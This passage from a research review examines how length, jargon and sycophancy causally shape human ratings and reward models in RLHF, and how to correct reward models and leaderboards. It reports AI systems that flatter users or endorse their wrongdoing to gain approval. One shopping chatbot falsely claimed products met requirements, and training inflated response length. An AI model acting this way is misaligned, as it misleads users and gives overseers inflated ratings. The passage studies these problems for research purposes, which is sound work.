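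The jargon result also shows that correlations can mislead. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained any, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. This may be because technical answers in the training data were often better in other ways. The gap was reversed for lists, where people chose the formatted response 65.5% of the time in the training data and about 90% in the experiment.

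These comparisons are inexact because different people made the choices and an isolated change is easier to notice. The jargon pairs also had an unusually strong contrast, since one instruction asked for advanced jargon and the other for language that a non-expert could easily understand.

The published rates are not the chances that an individual rater will choose a response. They appear to leave out ties and split votes, since 33.7% is 30 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority. Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If each rater independently chooses the longer version with probability $p$, the majority chooses it with probability

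$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

A majority rate of 33.7% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.39$.

The raters also often disagreed with each other. The researchers scored a unanimous pair as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 67%. Three people choosing at random, without ties, would average 75%, and the raters averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. The even split on sycophancy may mean that people were indifferent, or that they did not notice the difference, since the researchers had told the rewriter not to overdo the changes.

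This study came close to isolating single features, but it still estimates the effect of a pair of rewriting instructions. The vagueness instructions, for example, replaced depth on one aspect of a topic with brief mentions of many. The plainer version of each response also went through a second rewrite, and if that improved it further, the improvement could explain part of people's apparent dislike of length.

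Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in both versions, so the first stage for length is already available. If the longer version had 100 more words on average, then with $p = 0.39$ the estimated effect would be $(0.39 - 0.50)/1 = -0.11$, or 11 percentage points fewer wins for every 100 extra words. A reanalysis should use the individual votes and check whether the number of facts also changed.

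The other features would need a graded measure, such as the share of technical terms. The texts of the formatting pairs would also need checking before any reanalysis, because the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the instruction for removing structure.

### Reversing which answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, 51 practising lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order. The system prompt specified excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including depth, precision and completeness, and the model wrote 50 answers at each level for every task. The software randomly picked one answer per level for each lawyer. The lawyers made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

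This is the effect of a quality instruction that changed many features at once. The excellent answers were also typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The higher-level answer won 66.9% of the time when lawyers compared answers, but only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, when they scored answers against a list of criteria. Using criteria may have kept the lawyers from rewarding length, or the criteria may not have covered real improvements in quality.

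The length-reversal test described earlier replaced each lower-quality answer with a version that was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. Twelve returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1).

The researchers' simple model splits these two rates into an advantage from being longer, $L$, and an advantage from everything else, $Q$:

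$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving these equations gives $L = 13.3$ points and $Q = 7.0$ points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3-point advantage, or about 66%. The 95% interval for this share is about 44% to 94%, without adjusting for similarities among judgments of the same task.

The split is wrong if rewriting the answers also changed their quality. If the longer answers contained useful analysis that reduced the excellent answer's other advantages by 10 points, $L$ would be 8.4 points and the share would be 41%. If padding instead made them worse, increasing those advantages by 10 points, the share would be 90%. The researchers therefore describe the 66% as associated with length, not caused by a bias towards it.

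The study also had no randomized control group, because every returning lawyer saw the reversed pairs. Some of the drop could reflect a change in how these lawyers judged the second time. Showing a random half of them the original pairs again would have measured that change.

For an instrumental-variable analysis, the researcher would randomly assign the requested word count and record the length of both answers. Suppose the answers in the follow-up differed by an average of 600 words, close to the median in the original comparisons. Making the shorter answer the longer one by the same amount would change the difference in length by 1,200 words, so a 26.7-point drop would be about 2.2 percentage points per 100 words.

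But an effect per word may be the wrong summary. In the original data, lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. They may have cared which answer was longer but not by how much. To test this, a reanalysis would need several randomly assigned word counts and a check on whether the longer answers contained more useful analysis.

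### Sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes. They then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. One of these experiments also randomised whether the reply had a warm or machine-like tone, and the other whether participants believed it came from a human or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

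The sycophantic responses got higher ratings in all three. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Response quality | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
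| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

People who chatted with the sycophantic model also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Their higher ratings are therefore weak evidence that the advice was good for them.

Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, which suggests that people were responding mainly to the content of the replies. But sycophantic replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so the experiments can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of one-sidedness. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore come from liking endorsement, disliking disapproval, or both.

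Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people did not want a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual. Their 1,510 US participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one, with the condition chosen at random for each task. The two chatbots had the same prompt, except that the sycophantic one was also encouraged to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

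The instruction clearly made the chatbot more sycophantic. On average, 77.3% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary chatbot. But participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable ($p < 0.01$ for both). They were also less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later conversation, though the evidence for this was weaker ($p < 0.10$). The researchers carried out one of the choices for a random 1% of participants, to give people a reason to choose honestly.

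### Why the results differ

The two studies covered different ranges of sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the alternative model disapproved of those actions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about average in sycophancy compared with 54 other models. Their more sycophantic version was far more agreeable than any typical model. People may therefore prefer a normal assistant to a critical one without wanting a more agreeable one.

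Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both ranges in one experiment. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, a baseline version had no special instruction, and two versions were mildly or strongly sycophantic. The table shows how each version behaved on separate benchmark questions and how participants rated it on five-point scales, with ratings given relative to the baseline and derived from the published differences between versions.

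| Version | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 50.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

Ratings rose from the objective version to the baseline and then levelled off. If the respect rating had kept rising with validation at the same rate, the mildly sycophantic version would have scored about 0.44 points above the baseline instead of slightly below it. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect, but a difference of 0.44 would probably have been visible.

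The prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement with them. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of each prompt as a whole.

The type of task may matter too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version seemed to help less, though this difference was not always significant. Participants may have found it less useful because it gave them less information. A person describing a quarrel with a friend may want reassurance as well as information.

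Another experiment suggests that some people want more agreement than a neutral assistant offers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another system to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

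This result could still fit the pattern in the table if the neutral system was less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. It also shows that the choice of outcome matters, because people may want to keep talking to a system that makes them feel understood even if they don't find its advice especially useful. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about usefulness and enjoyment after a decision, so their participants had more reason to consider whether the chatbot had helped.

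The method of comparison is a less convincing explanation. Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated only one model, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to both chatbots and could notice that one was sycophantic. But the 500 people who tried all three systems could notice this too, and most still chose the sycophantic one.

The difference in range has the best support, because Naveed and Fain observed the levelling-off within a single study. To test the effect of the task, someone would have to use the same prompts for both personal conflicts and practical decisions.

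### From a sycophantic instruction to the effect of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann have most of what an instrumental-variable analysis needs: a random instruction, people's evaluations, and a measure of sycophancy for each conversation. The instruction raised the share of supporting considerations by 15.3 percentage points. If it reduced enjoyment by 0.15 standard deviations (an invented figure), dividing that reduction by 15.3 would give a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations for every 10-point increase in the share.

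The exclusion restriction probably fails, because the instruction also made the chatbot more agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. If people disliked only the flattery, the calculation would wrongly show that they disliked the arguments.

The experiment may offer a way to separate these features, because the researchers also randomly assigned the underlying model, GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. If the instruction mostly changed the arguments in one model and the flattery in the other, its effects within the two models could serve as two instruments. The analysis would control for the model, since people might prefer one for unrelated reasons. It would also have to assume that people react the same way to a given amount of flattery from either model.

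Agreeableness would need a third instrument. Using variation across the 30 tasks would provide more instruments, but flattery may affect someone estimating a tax bill differently from someone deciding how much to give away.

Estimating the effect of endorsement from the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues would require a record of whether the chatbot endorsed the participant's actions in each conversation. Suppose it did so for 85% of people in the sycophantic group and 10% in the other. If endorsement were the only relevant difference, the 0.46-point gain in quality ratings would imply that endorsement raised ratings by $0.46/(0.85 - 0.10) \approx 0.61$ points. A researcher would also have to measure how much each conversation addressed the other person's perspective.

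This calculation would add little to the experiments with imagined disputes, because the researchers fixed what each reply said in advance, so anyone assigned a sycophantic reply read an endorsement. Testing replies to many more disputes would be more useful, because four disputes are too few to show how much the result depends on the particular situations and wording.

Naveed and Fain's benchmark figures can't serve as the first stage of their own experiment, because they describe how the model answered other people's questions. The model may validate users more or less often in a conversation about plastic bans. Someone would need to score the participants' own conversations for validation, acceptance of the user's framing, and tone. The analysis should also estimate the effect of moving from the objective version to the baseline separately from the effects of moving beyond the baseline.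 A single ratio for all four versions would average a large effect with one close to zero, and would suggest that making an ordinary assistant more agreeable still raises its ratings.

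## Experiments that changed what raters knew or were told

Randomly adding flattery to responses can show that flattery raises ratings, but not whether raters would still reward it if they knew the advice around it was wrong. Researchers can test this by also randomising what raters know.

Suppose that in the invented study of length, a second coin toss decides whether a rater learns which claims in the response are correct before scoring it. The responses already exist, so this information can't affect their length, and the instruction adds the same number of words, $\pi$, in both groups. The effect of length then differs between informed and uninformed raters by

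$$\beta_{\text{informed}} - \beta_{\text{uninformed}} = \frac{\text{ITT}_{\text{informed}} - \text{ITT}_{\text{uninformed}}}{\pi},$$

where each ITT is the instruction's effect on ratings in that group. If the instruction adds 60 words and raises uninformed ratings by 1.5 points but informed ratings by only 0.3, the effect of length is 2.5 points per 100 words for uninformed raters and 0.5 for informed ones. Most of the reward for length would then depend on raters not knowing what was true.

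With 8,000 ratings split evenly between the groups, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The information might also affect ratings partly by drawing attention to accuracy. To check this, the researcher could remind a third group that accuracy matters without telling them which claims are correct.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

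*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings before and after people learned whether a chatbot's advice had been good. The 200 participants shopped for products with hidden features and had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. They asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

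The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two chatbots. An AI model supplied the ratings used to train both. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The table shows how participants rated them on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
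| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The choice of chatbot made no apparent difference in the first ratings, but the second ratings were 1.06 points higher for the chatbot trained on outcomes. Among people who used the other chatbot, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out. That chatbot had sometimes falsely claimed that products met the requirement.

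Every participant gave the two ratings in the same order, so some of the change could come from being asked twice. But this can't easily explain why the ratings fell for only one chatbot. More generally, outcomes can depend on luck, so someone who loses money after sound investment advice may rate the advice badly in hindsight. Luck mattered little in the shopping task because the chatbot could see the hidden features.

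### Separating agreement from correctness

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in May 2026 that randomises whether raters learn the truth before or after rating. They appear not to have published results as of December 2026.

In one experiment, researchers planned to recruit 800 US adults who passed three attention checks. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of them, they then see an AI response, report how likely it is to be correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. They have financial or practical incentives to answer accurately and report their beliefs honestly. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers adapt a method from hiring research, in which employers rate invented CVs and then receive real candidates who match their ratings.

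The design has eight groups of 100 people, which differ in three ways:

- The questions cover either English usage and maths or political and social facts that people often get wrong.
- Respondents learn the correct answer either before or after they rate the AI response.
- When a respondent is wrong, the AI agrees with a probability of either 0.45 or 0.25.

The software also randomises the AI's answer to each question. If the respondent is right, the AI agrees 75% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option. If the respondent is wrong, the software uses a separate set of probabilities.

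| AI's answer when the respondent is wrong | High-agreement group | Low-agreement group |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's wrong answer | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The correct answer | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| A different wrong answer | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Each answer comes with one of ten explanation templates, also chosen at random, and a generic justification for the question. This addresses a problem in the sycophancy experiments that varied only the response, where agreement often came with a different tone or different arguments. However, the templated explanations may be less persuasive than a real assistant's.

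The cleanest test of liking for agreement uses questions that both the respondent and the AI got wrong. Let $A$ be the average rating when the AI repeats the respondent's mistake, minus the average when it makes a different one. Among people who already know the truth, $A_{\text{informed}}$ measures how much they like agreement when they know it is mistaken. Among people who don't, $A_{\text{uninformed}}$ also includes the effect of believing that the AI is right. The difference,

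$$A_{\text{uninformed}} - A_{\text{informed}},$$

measures the contribution of that mistaken belief. Suppose uninformed people give 3.8 stars to a response that shares their mistake and 2.6 to one that makes a different mistake, while informed people give 1.9 and 1.4. Agreement is then worth 1.2 stars to uninformed people and 0.5 to informed ones, so mistaken belief accounts for the other 0.7.

Several things could distort this split. Informed people may give both wrong answers close to zero stars, which leaves little room for a preference to appear. Learning they were wrong may also change how they feel about an AI that made the same mistake. And the respondent's own wrong answer is probably tempting, while the AI's different wrong answer is random. Raters may forgive a tempting mistake more easily than a silly one, which would look like a preference for agreement. An analysis could reduce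 this last problem by comparing ratings of the same wrong option from people who chose it and people who chose another wrong option.

Caprini and colleagues also plan to compare correct responses that agree with correct responses that disagree. This comparison is weaker because a correct AI agrees only with respondents who are right and disagrees only with those who are wrong. Controls for the respondent and the question remove some of the difference between these groups, but who knows the answer to which question isn't random. The software does randomise whether a respondent who is wrong sees a correction or agreement, so comparing those responses among informed people would show whether they prefer being corrected to having an AI share their mistake.

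The study should be large enough for its main test. The researchers calculate that, among informed people, they can detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between wrong responses that agree and wrong responses that disagree, and the smallest effect in their pilot was 0.62.

### The agreement rate as an instrument

The software assigns agreement directly, so no instrument is needed to estimate how agreement affects the rating of a single response. An instrument would be useful for outcomes that the researchers measure once per person, such as how well people predict their score on the last ten questions. People who see more agreement might become overconfident, but knowledge is a confounder because the AI agrees more often with right answers.

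The randomly assigned agreement rate avoids this. Suppose a typical respondent gets 12 of the 30 questions wrong. The AI repeats an average of 5.4 of those mistakes in the high-agreement group and 3.0 in the low-agreement group, so the first stage is a difference of 2.4 responses. If the total number of agreeing responses has a standard deviation of 3, F is about 128, so the instrument is strong. If the high rate raised people's predicted score by 0.24 questions, the estimated effect would be $0.24/2.4 = 0.1$ questions per extra agreeing response.

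The exclusion restriction is less secure because the two groups also see different numbers of other kinds of responses. With 12 wrong answers, the high-agreement group sees 2.4 more agreeing responses, in place of about 2.0 responses that make a different mistake and 0.4 correct ones. People in the low-agreement group may trust the AI less because it makes more strange mistakes, and people in the high-agreement group have slightly fewer chances to learn from a correction. The estimate is therefore the effect of replacing this mix of responses with agreement. Setting the probability of a correct answer to 0.45 in both groups would remove the difference in accuracy, but agreement would still replace other mistakes.

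### Changing how people express a preference

Even a fully informed rater has to interpret a question such as "Which do you prefer?" In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change the rule people use to answer it. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it moves around a grid, and then compared pairs of short routes. The experimenters had taught participants the value of everything in the game, and could therefore calculate which route each rule favoured.

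One rule adds up the points in each route. The other uses regret, which measures how far each move falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best total score the vehicle can still achieve from position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best it can achieve after making move $a_t$. A route that collects a nearby coin may earn more points than one that heads straight for a valuable goal, but it has more regret.

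The researchers tried three interventions: showing people each route's points or regret without telling them to use it, teaching them to calculate one of these quantities and apply it, and changing only the question. They intended "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the points rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended rule, compared with a control group.

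| Intervention | People per group | Points rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out. The control group's choices in the new game were also already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to get people to follow a rule that considers where a route ends up as well as its points. It did not significantly move their choices towards that rule, but it did move them towards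 the regret rule.

The evidence from the small groups is probably weaker than the significance tests suggest. The researchers randomised people, with nine or ten in each group, but the tests compare individual choices.

### Revealing values or imposing a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards. This claim is plausible in a game where the experimenters set the rewards. People who rate AI responses bring their own goals, and training them to follow a rule may simply replace those goals. If a researcher tells raters to ignore length and length then has no effect, the result shows that they followed the instruction. By contrast, raters who are told that two responses contain the same facts can still decide how much the extra words matter.

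Changing the question raters answer is harder to classify. A person can think that buying a winning lottery ticket had a good outcome but was a bad decision. Both judgments are sincere, so asking for either one doesn't distort the person's values, but the researcher decides which to collect. Similarly, raters may find one response more enjoyable and another more useful, and neither result shows how much they care about enjoyment compared with usefulness.

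Consistent answers do not prove that a rater's preference is genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives equivalent wordings, fits with related attitudes and predicts behaviour. But they note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test even if the researcher meant "emotionally supportive". Training could also make raters apply a rule consistently even if they do not personally agree with it. A better check is behaviour, such as whether trained raters later choose to use the assistant they rated highly.

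Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much in estimating what they value. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as if the person had chosen it. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response's "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

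Some of these people may have had no strong preference to begin with. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and the justification page didn't let them compare the two responses again. Still, the experiment is good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a considered preference.

### Suggestions, effort and the rater's state

A task can change people's judgments even when nobody intends to influence them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with an AI model's suggested labels and some without. In the main dataset, majority votes included 40% of GPT-4's labels when people didn't see its suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the page presented them. The share of its labels that all five annotators chose rose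 from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

People who saw suggestions also agreed with each other more, but this didn't show that their answers were right. They found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. GPT-4's measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues judged it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. These people were identifying themes, not choosing between responses, but showing raters an AI model's verdict before they score a response could easily have a similar effect. A study of informed ratings should therefore give raters independently checked facts.

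The effort needed to reject an answer can also affect people's judgments. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This requirement made people more likely to accept wrong figures, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A rating page that asks for an explanation only after a low score might therefore raise scores even if raters don't like the responses any more.

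A more speculative possibility is that stress changes what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the reward depends on the rater's state $s$, such as their mood or level of strain. The probability that response $y$ beats $y'$ in the whole dataset is then an average over those states:

$$\bar p(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = E_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big].$$

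Suppose 40% of ratings come from people under strain, who choose a reassuring response over a plain one 70% of the time, while everyone else is evenly split. The reassuring response wins 58% of the time overall. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 50%.

Randomly assigning the two responses would not solve this problem, because the estimated effect of reassurance would still apply only to that group of raters. The effect might be much smaller for people who feel calmer, including many of the assistant's users.

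Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with five testable predictions, but have not yet tested it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not from ranking AI responses. Strain could carry over from moderation to ranking when the same workers do both, or it could come from distressing material in the responses they rank. A company whose workers already do both could randomly assign some a break before ranking and compare how much each group favours reassuring responses. If breaks reduced strain but didn't change this preference, the carry-over explanation would become less plausible.

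## Using the estimates in reward models and evaluations

Suppose the invented study was sound, and an extra 100 words raises ratings by 2.5 points. A developer could use this number to correct a reward model, and someone running a leaderboard could use it to compare models that write at different lengths. Both would apply it to responses, questions and people outside the study.

### How far an estimate carries

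The study's local average treatment effect describes increases in length from about 200 to 260 words, on the prompts where the instruction made responses longer. Extrapolating linearly from 200 to 1,000 words would predict a gain of 20 points, but ratings might level off at 300 words and fall after 500.

This becomes a practical problem in training, because a model rewarded for every extra word will keep adding words. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning doubled an open model's average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that discouraged needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8.

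A developer can stop rewarding length beyond the tested range, or repeat the experiment on the trained model. If the trained model's responses now average 400 words, the new experiment should randomise length around 400.

The effect of length on ratings may also be nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a flexible curve to the relation between length and reward because earlier corrections had ignored the shape of that relation or assumed it was linear. Their curve describes a reward model's scores, however, and estimating one for human raters would require randomly assigning several target lengths and collecting many more ratings.

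### Correcting a reward model

In the invented study of choices, a 60-word lead raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Suppose a reward model scores the same pairs and predicts 57%. In the log odds that the Bradley-Terry model uses, people give 100 words a weight of about $\beta = 0.2$, and the reward model gives them $w = 0.5$. With length $L(y)$ in hundreds of words, the corrected reward is

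$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - (w - \beta)\,L(y),$$

which subtracts 0.3 for every 100 words. Subtracting the full 0.5 would remove something that raters reward. If $\beta$ were zero, the whole 0.5 would be an error, and the developer should remove it.

The 95% interval for $\beta$ is about 0.13 to 0.27, so the right correction is probably between 0.23 and 0.37. A small study might give an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. That interval would be a poor reason to set $\beta$ to zero, because it is also consistent with the reward model being right.

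Corrections to reward models risk removing too much. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues) reports that earlier corrections for length made reward models less accurate by neglecting its legitimate influence on preferences. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a model to be concise significantly reduced how expert it seemed, though the judge was an AI.

Even a precise estimate doesn't settle whether the developer should reward the feature. If informed raters value length less than uninformed ones do, as in the earlier example, a developer who wants to satisfy informed preferences should use the smaller estimate. Ratings can also leave out harm to other people. The sycophantic advice that Cheng and colleagues tested got higher ratings but made people less willing to repair a relationship. A developer could reasonably refuse to reward such advice, however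 much it raises ratings.

### Training a reward model to ignore a feature

Several methods already use altered responses to train reward models, but they assume that the feature they target is worthless instead of estimating how much raters value it. In *RRM* (robust reward model), an early example, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assumed that a preference should depend on how well a response fits its prompt, and that anything that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold type, is an artifact.

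To teach a reward model this, they swapped responses between prompts. They labeled a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts as tied. The new pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.61% to 84.15%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. A language model tuned with the new reward model wrote shorter responses (1,723 characters on average instead of 2,416) and won 43.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 in an automatic evaluation, up from 41.1%.

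The tie rule is weak evidence about length. Even if a long answer to the wrong question is as useless as a short one, length may still have value in an answer to the right question. The rule also had little effect, since the win rate was 43.2% without the tied pairs.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, added changes in content. Their method, Crome, asks an AI model which qualities should determine the reward, such as factuality and relevance. The AI model then rewrites responses to improve or damage one quality at a time, and the better version counts as the winner. Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated question and treats them as ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between two tied responses, training minimises

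$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the tie discourages the reward model from giving credit for the length.

With one 9-billion-parameter base model, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 82.54% for the 2024 method and 81.22% for ordinary training. In the Bradley-Terry version of the same experiment, Crome led the 2024 method by only 2 points. The researchers also used reward models to choose the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 44.8% of cases, the ordinary reward model's choice better in 21.9%, and the rest as ties.

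Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the response's causal qualities, which an AI model has to identify. If the AI model leaves out warmth, the reward model can still learn to reward it from the original preference data, but not from the rewrites. The developer would need human ratings to find out whether the omission matters.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) study length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 pairs of responses in which the longer one had won and used an AI model to make versions with the same content at a different length and versions with different content at about the same length. A reward model then ranked the responses again. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of the changes in length reversed the reward model's choice, which the researchers took as evidence of length bias.

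Suppose the reward model scores a long response A above a short response B, but scores B higher once A is trimmed to B's length. Kim and colleagues add the trimmed pair to the training data with B labeled as the better response. They also add pairs in which the original response is labeled better than an equally long version with worse content. No person judges the new pairs, and because the two responses in each are about equally long, the pairs can't train the reward model to score longer responses higher.

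Correcting the reward model raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on public comparisons in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response, though this was still no better than chance. A language model trained with the corrected reward model wrote responses that were 45% shorter, and its win rate in an automatic evaluation rose from 28.45% to 32.55%. After adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 18.97% to 37.18%.

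The adjusted figure can't show whether the method discarded something people value, because the adjustment removes credit for length. The smaller rise in the unadjusted win rate is better evidence that the shorter responses were good, though it does not come from human raters. A developer could test this directly by showing people the original and trimmed versions in random order before training. If they were indifferent, training the reward model to ignore length would be justified. If they preferred the longer version, the developer could keep the part of the reward that matched their preference.

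More recent work makes similar assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that is allowed to affect the reward and a part that is not, and gives length and sycophancy as examples of the second. Excluding length would be a mistake when a user asks for an answer of a particular length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* addresses that case by separating preferences about meaning from the user's length requirements.

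### Checking what training does with the correction

A length correction based on a sound estimate can still have unwanted effects, because length is related to other features that a model can change. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with a penalty on each token. With the largest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

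The researchers chose the size of the penalty themselves rather than estimating it from human ratings. A smaller correction, such as the 0.3 above, might do less damage, but a developer would have to check. Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but the researchers found elsewhere that AI replies endorsing someone's bad behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, so a length penalty could favour endorsement.

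Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't establish that a correction worked, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They construct four starting models for which the same correction produces identical test results. After training, one model improves, another improves but develops a different bias, and the other two get worse. The outcomes can differ because training produces new responses, whose features may be related in different ways from those in the test set.

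They re-examined a published length correction and found that, across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to give higher rewards to shorter responses, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the new responses. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another.

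### Length and style control on leaderboards

Public leaderboards adjust for length by regression. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment in 2024 that adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

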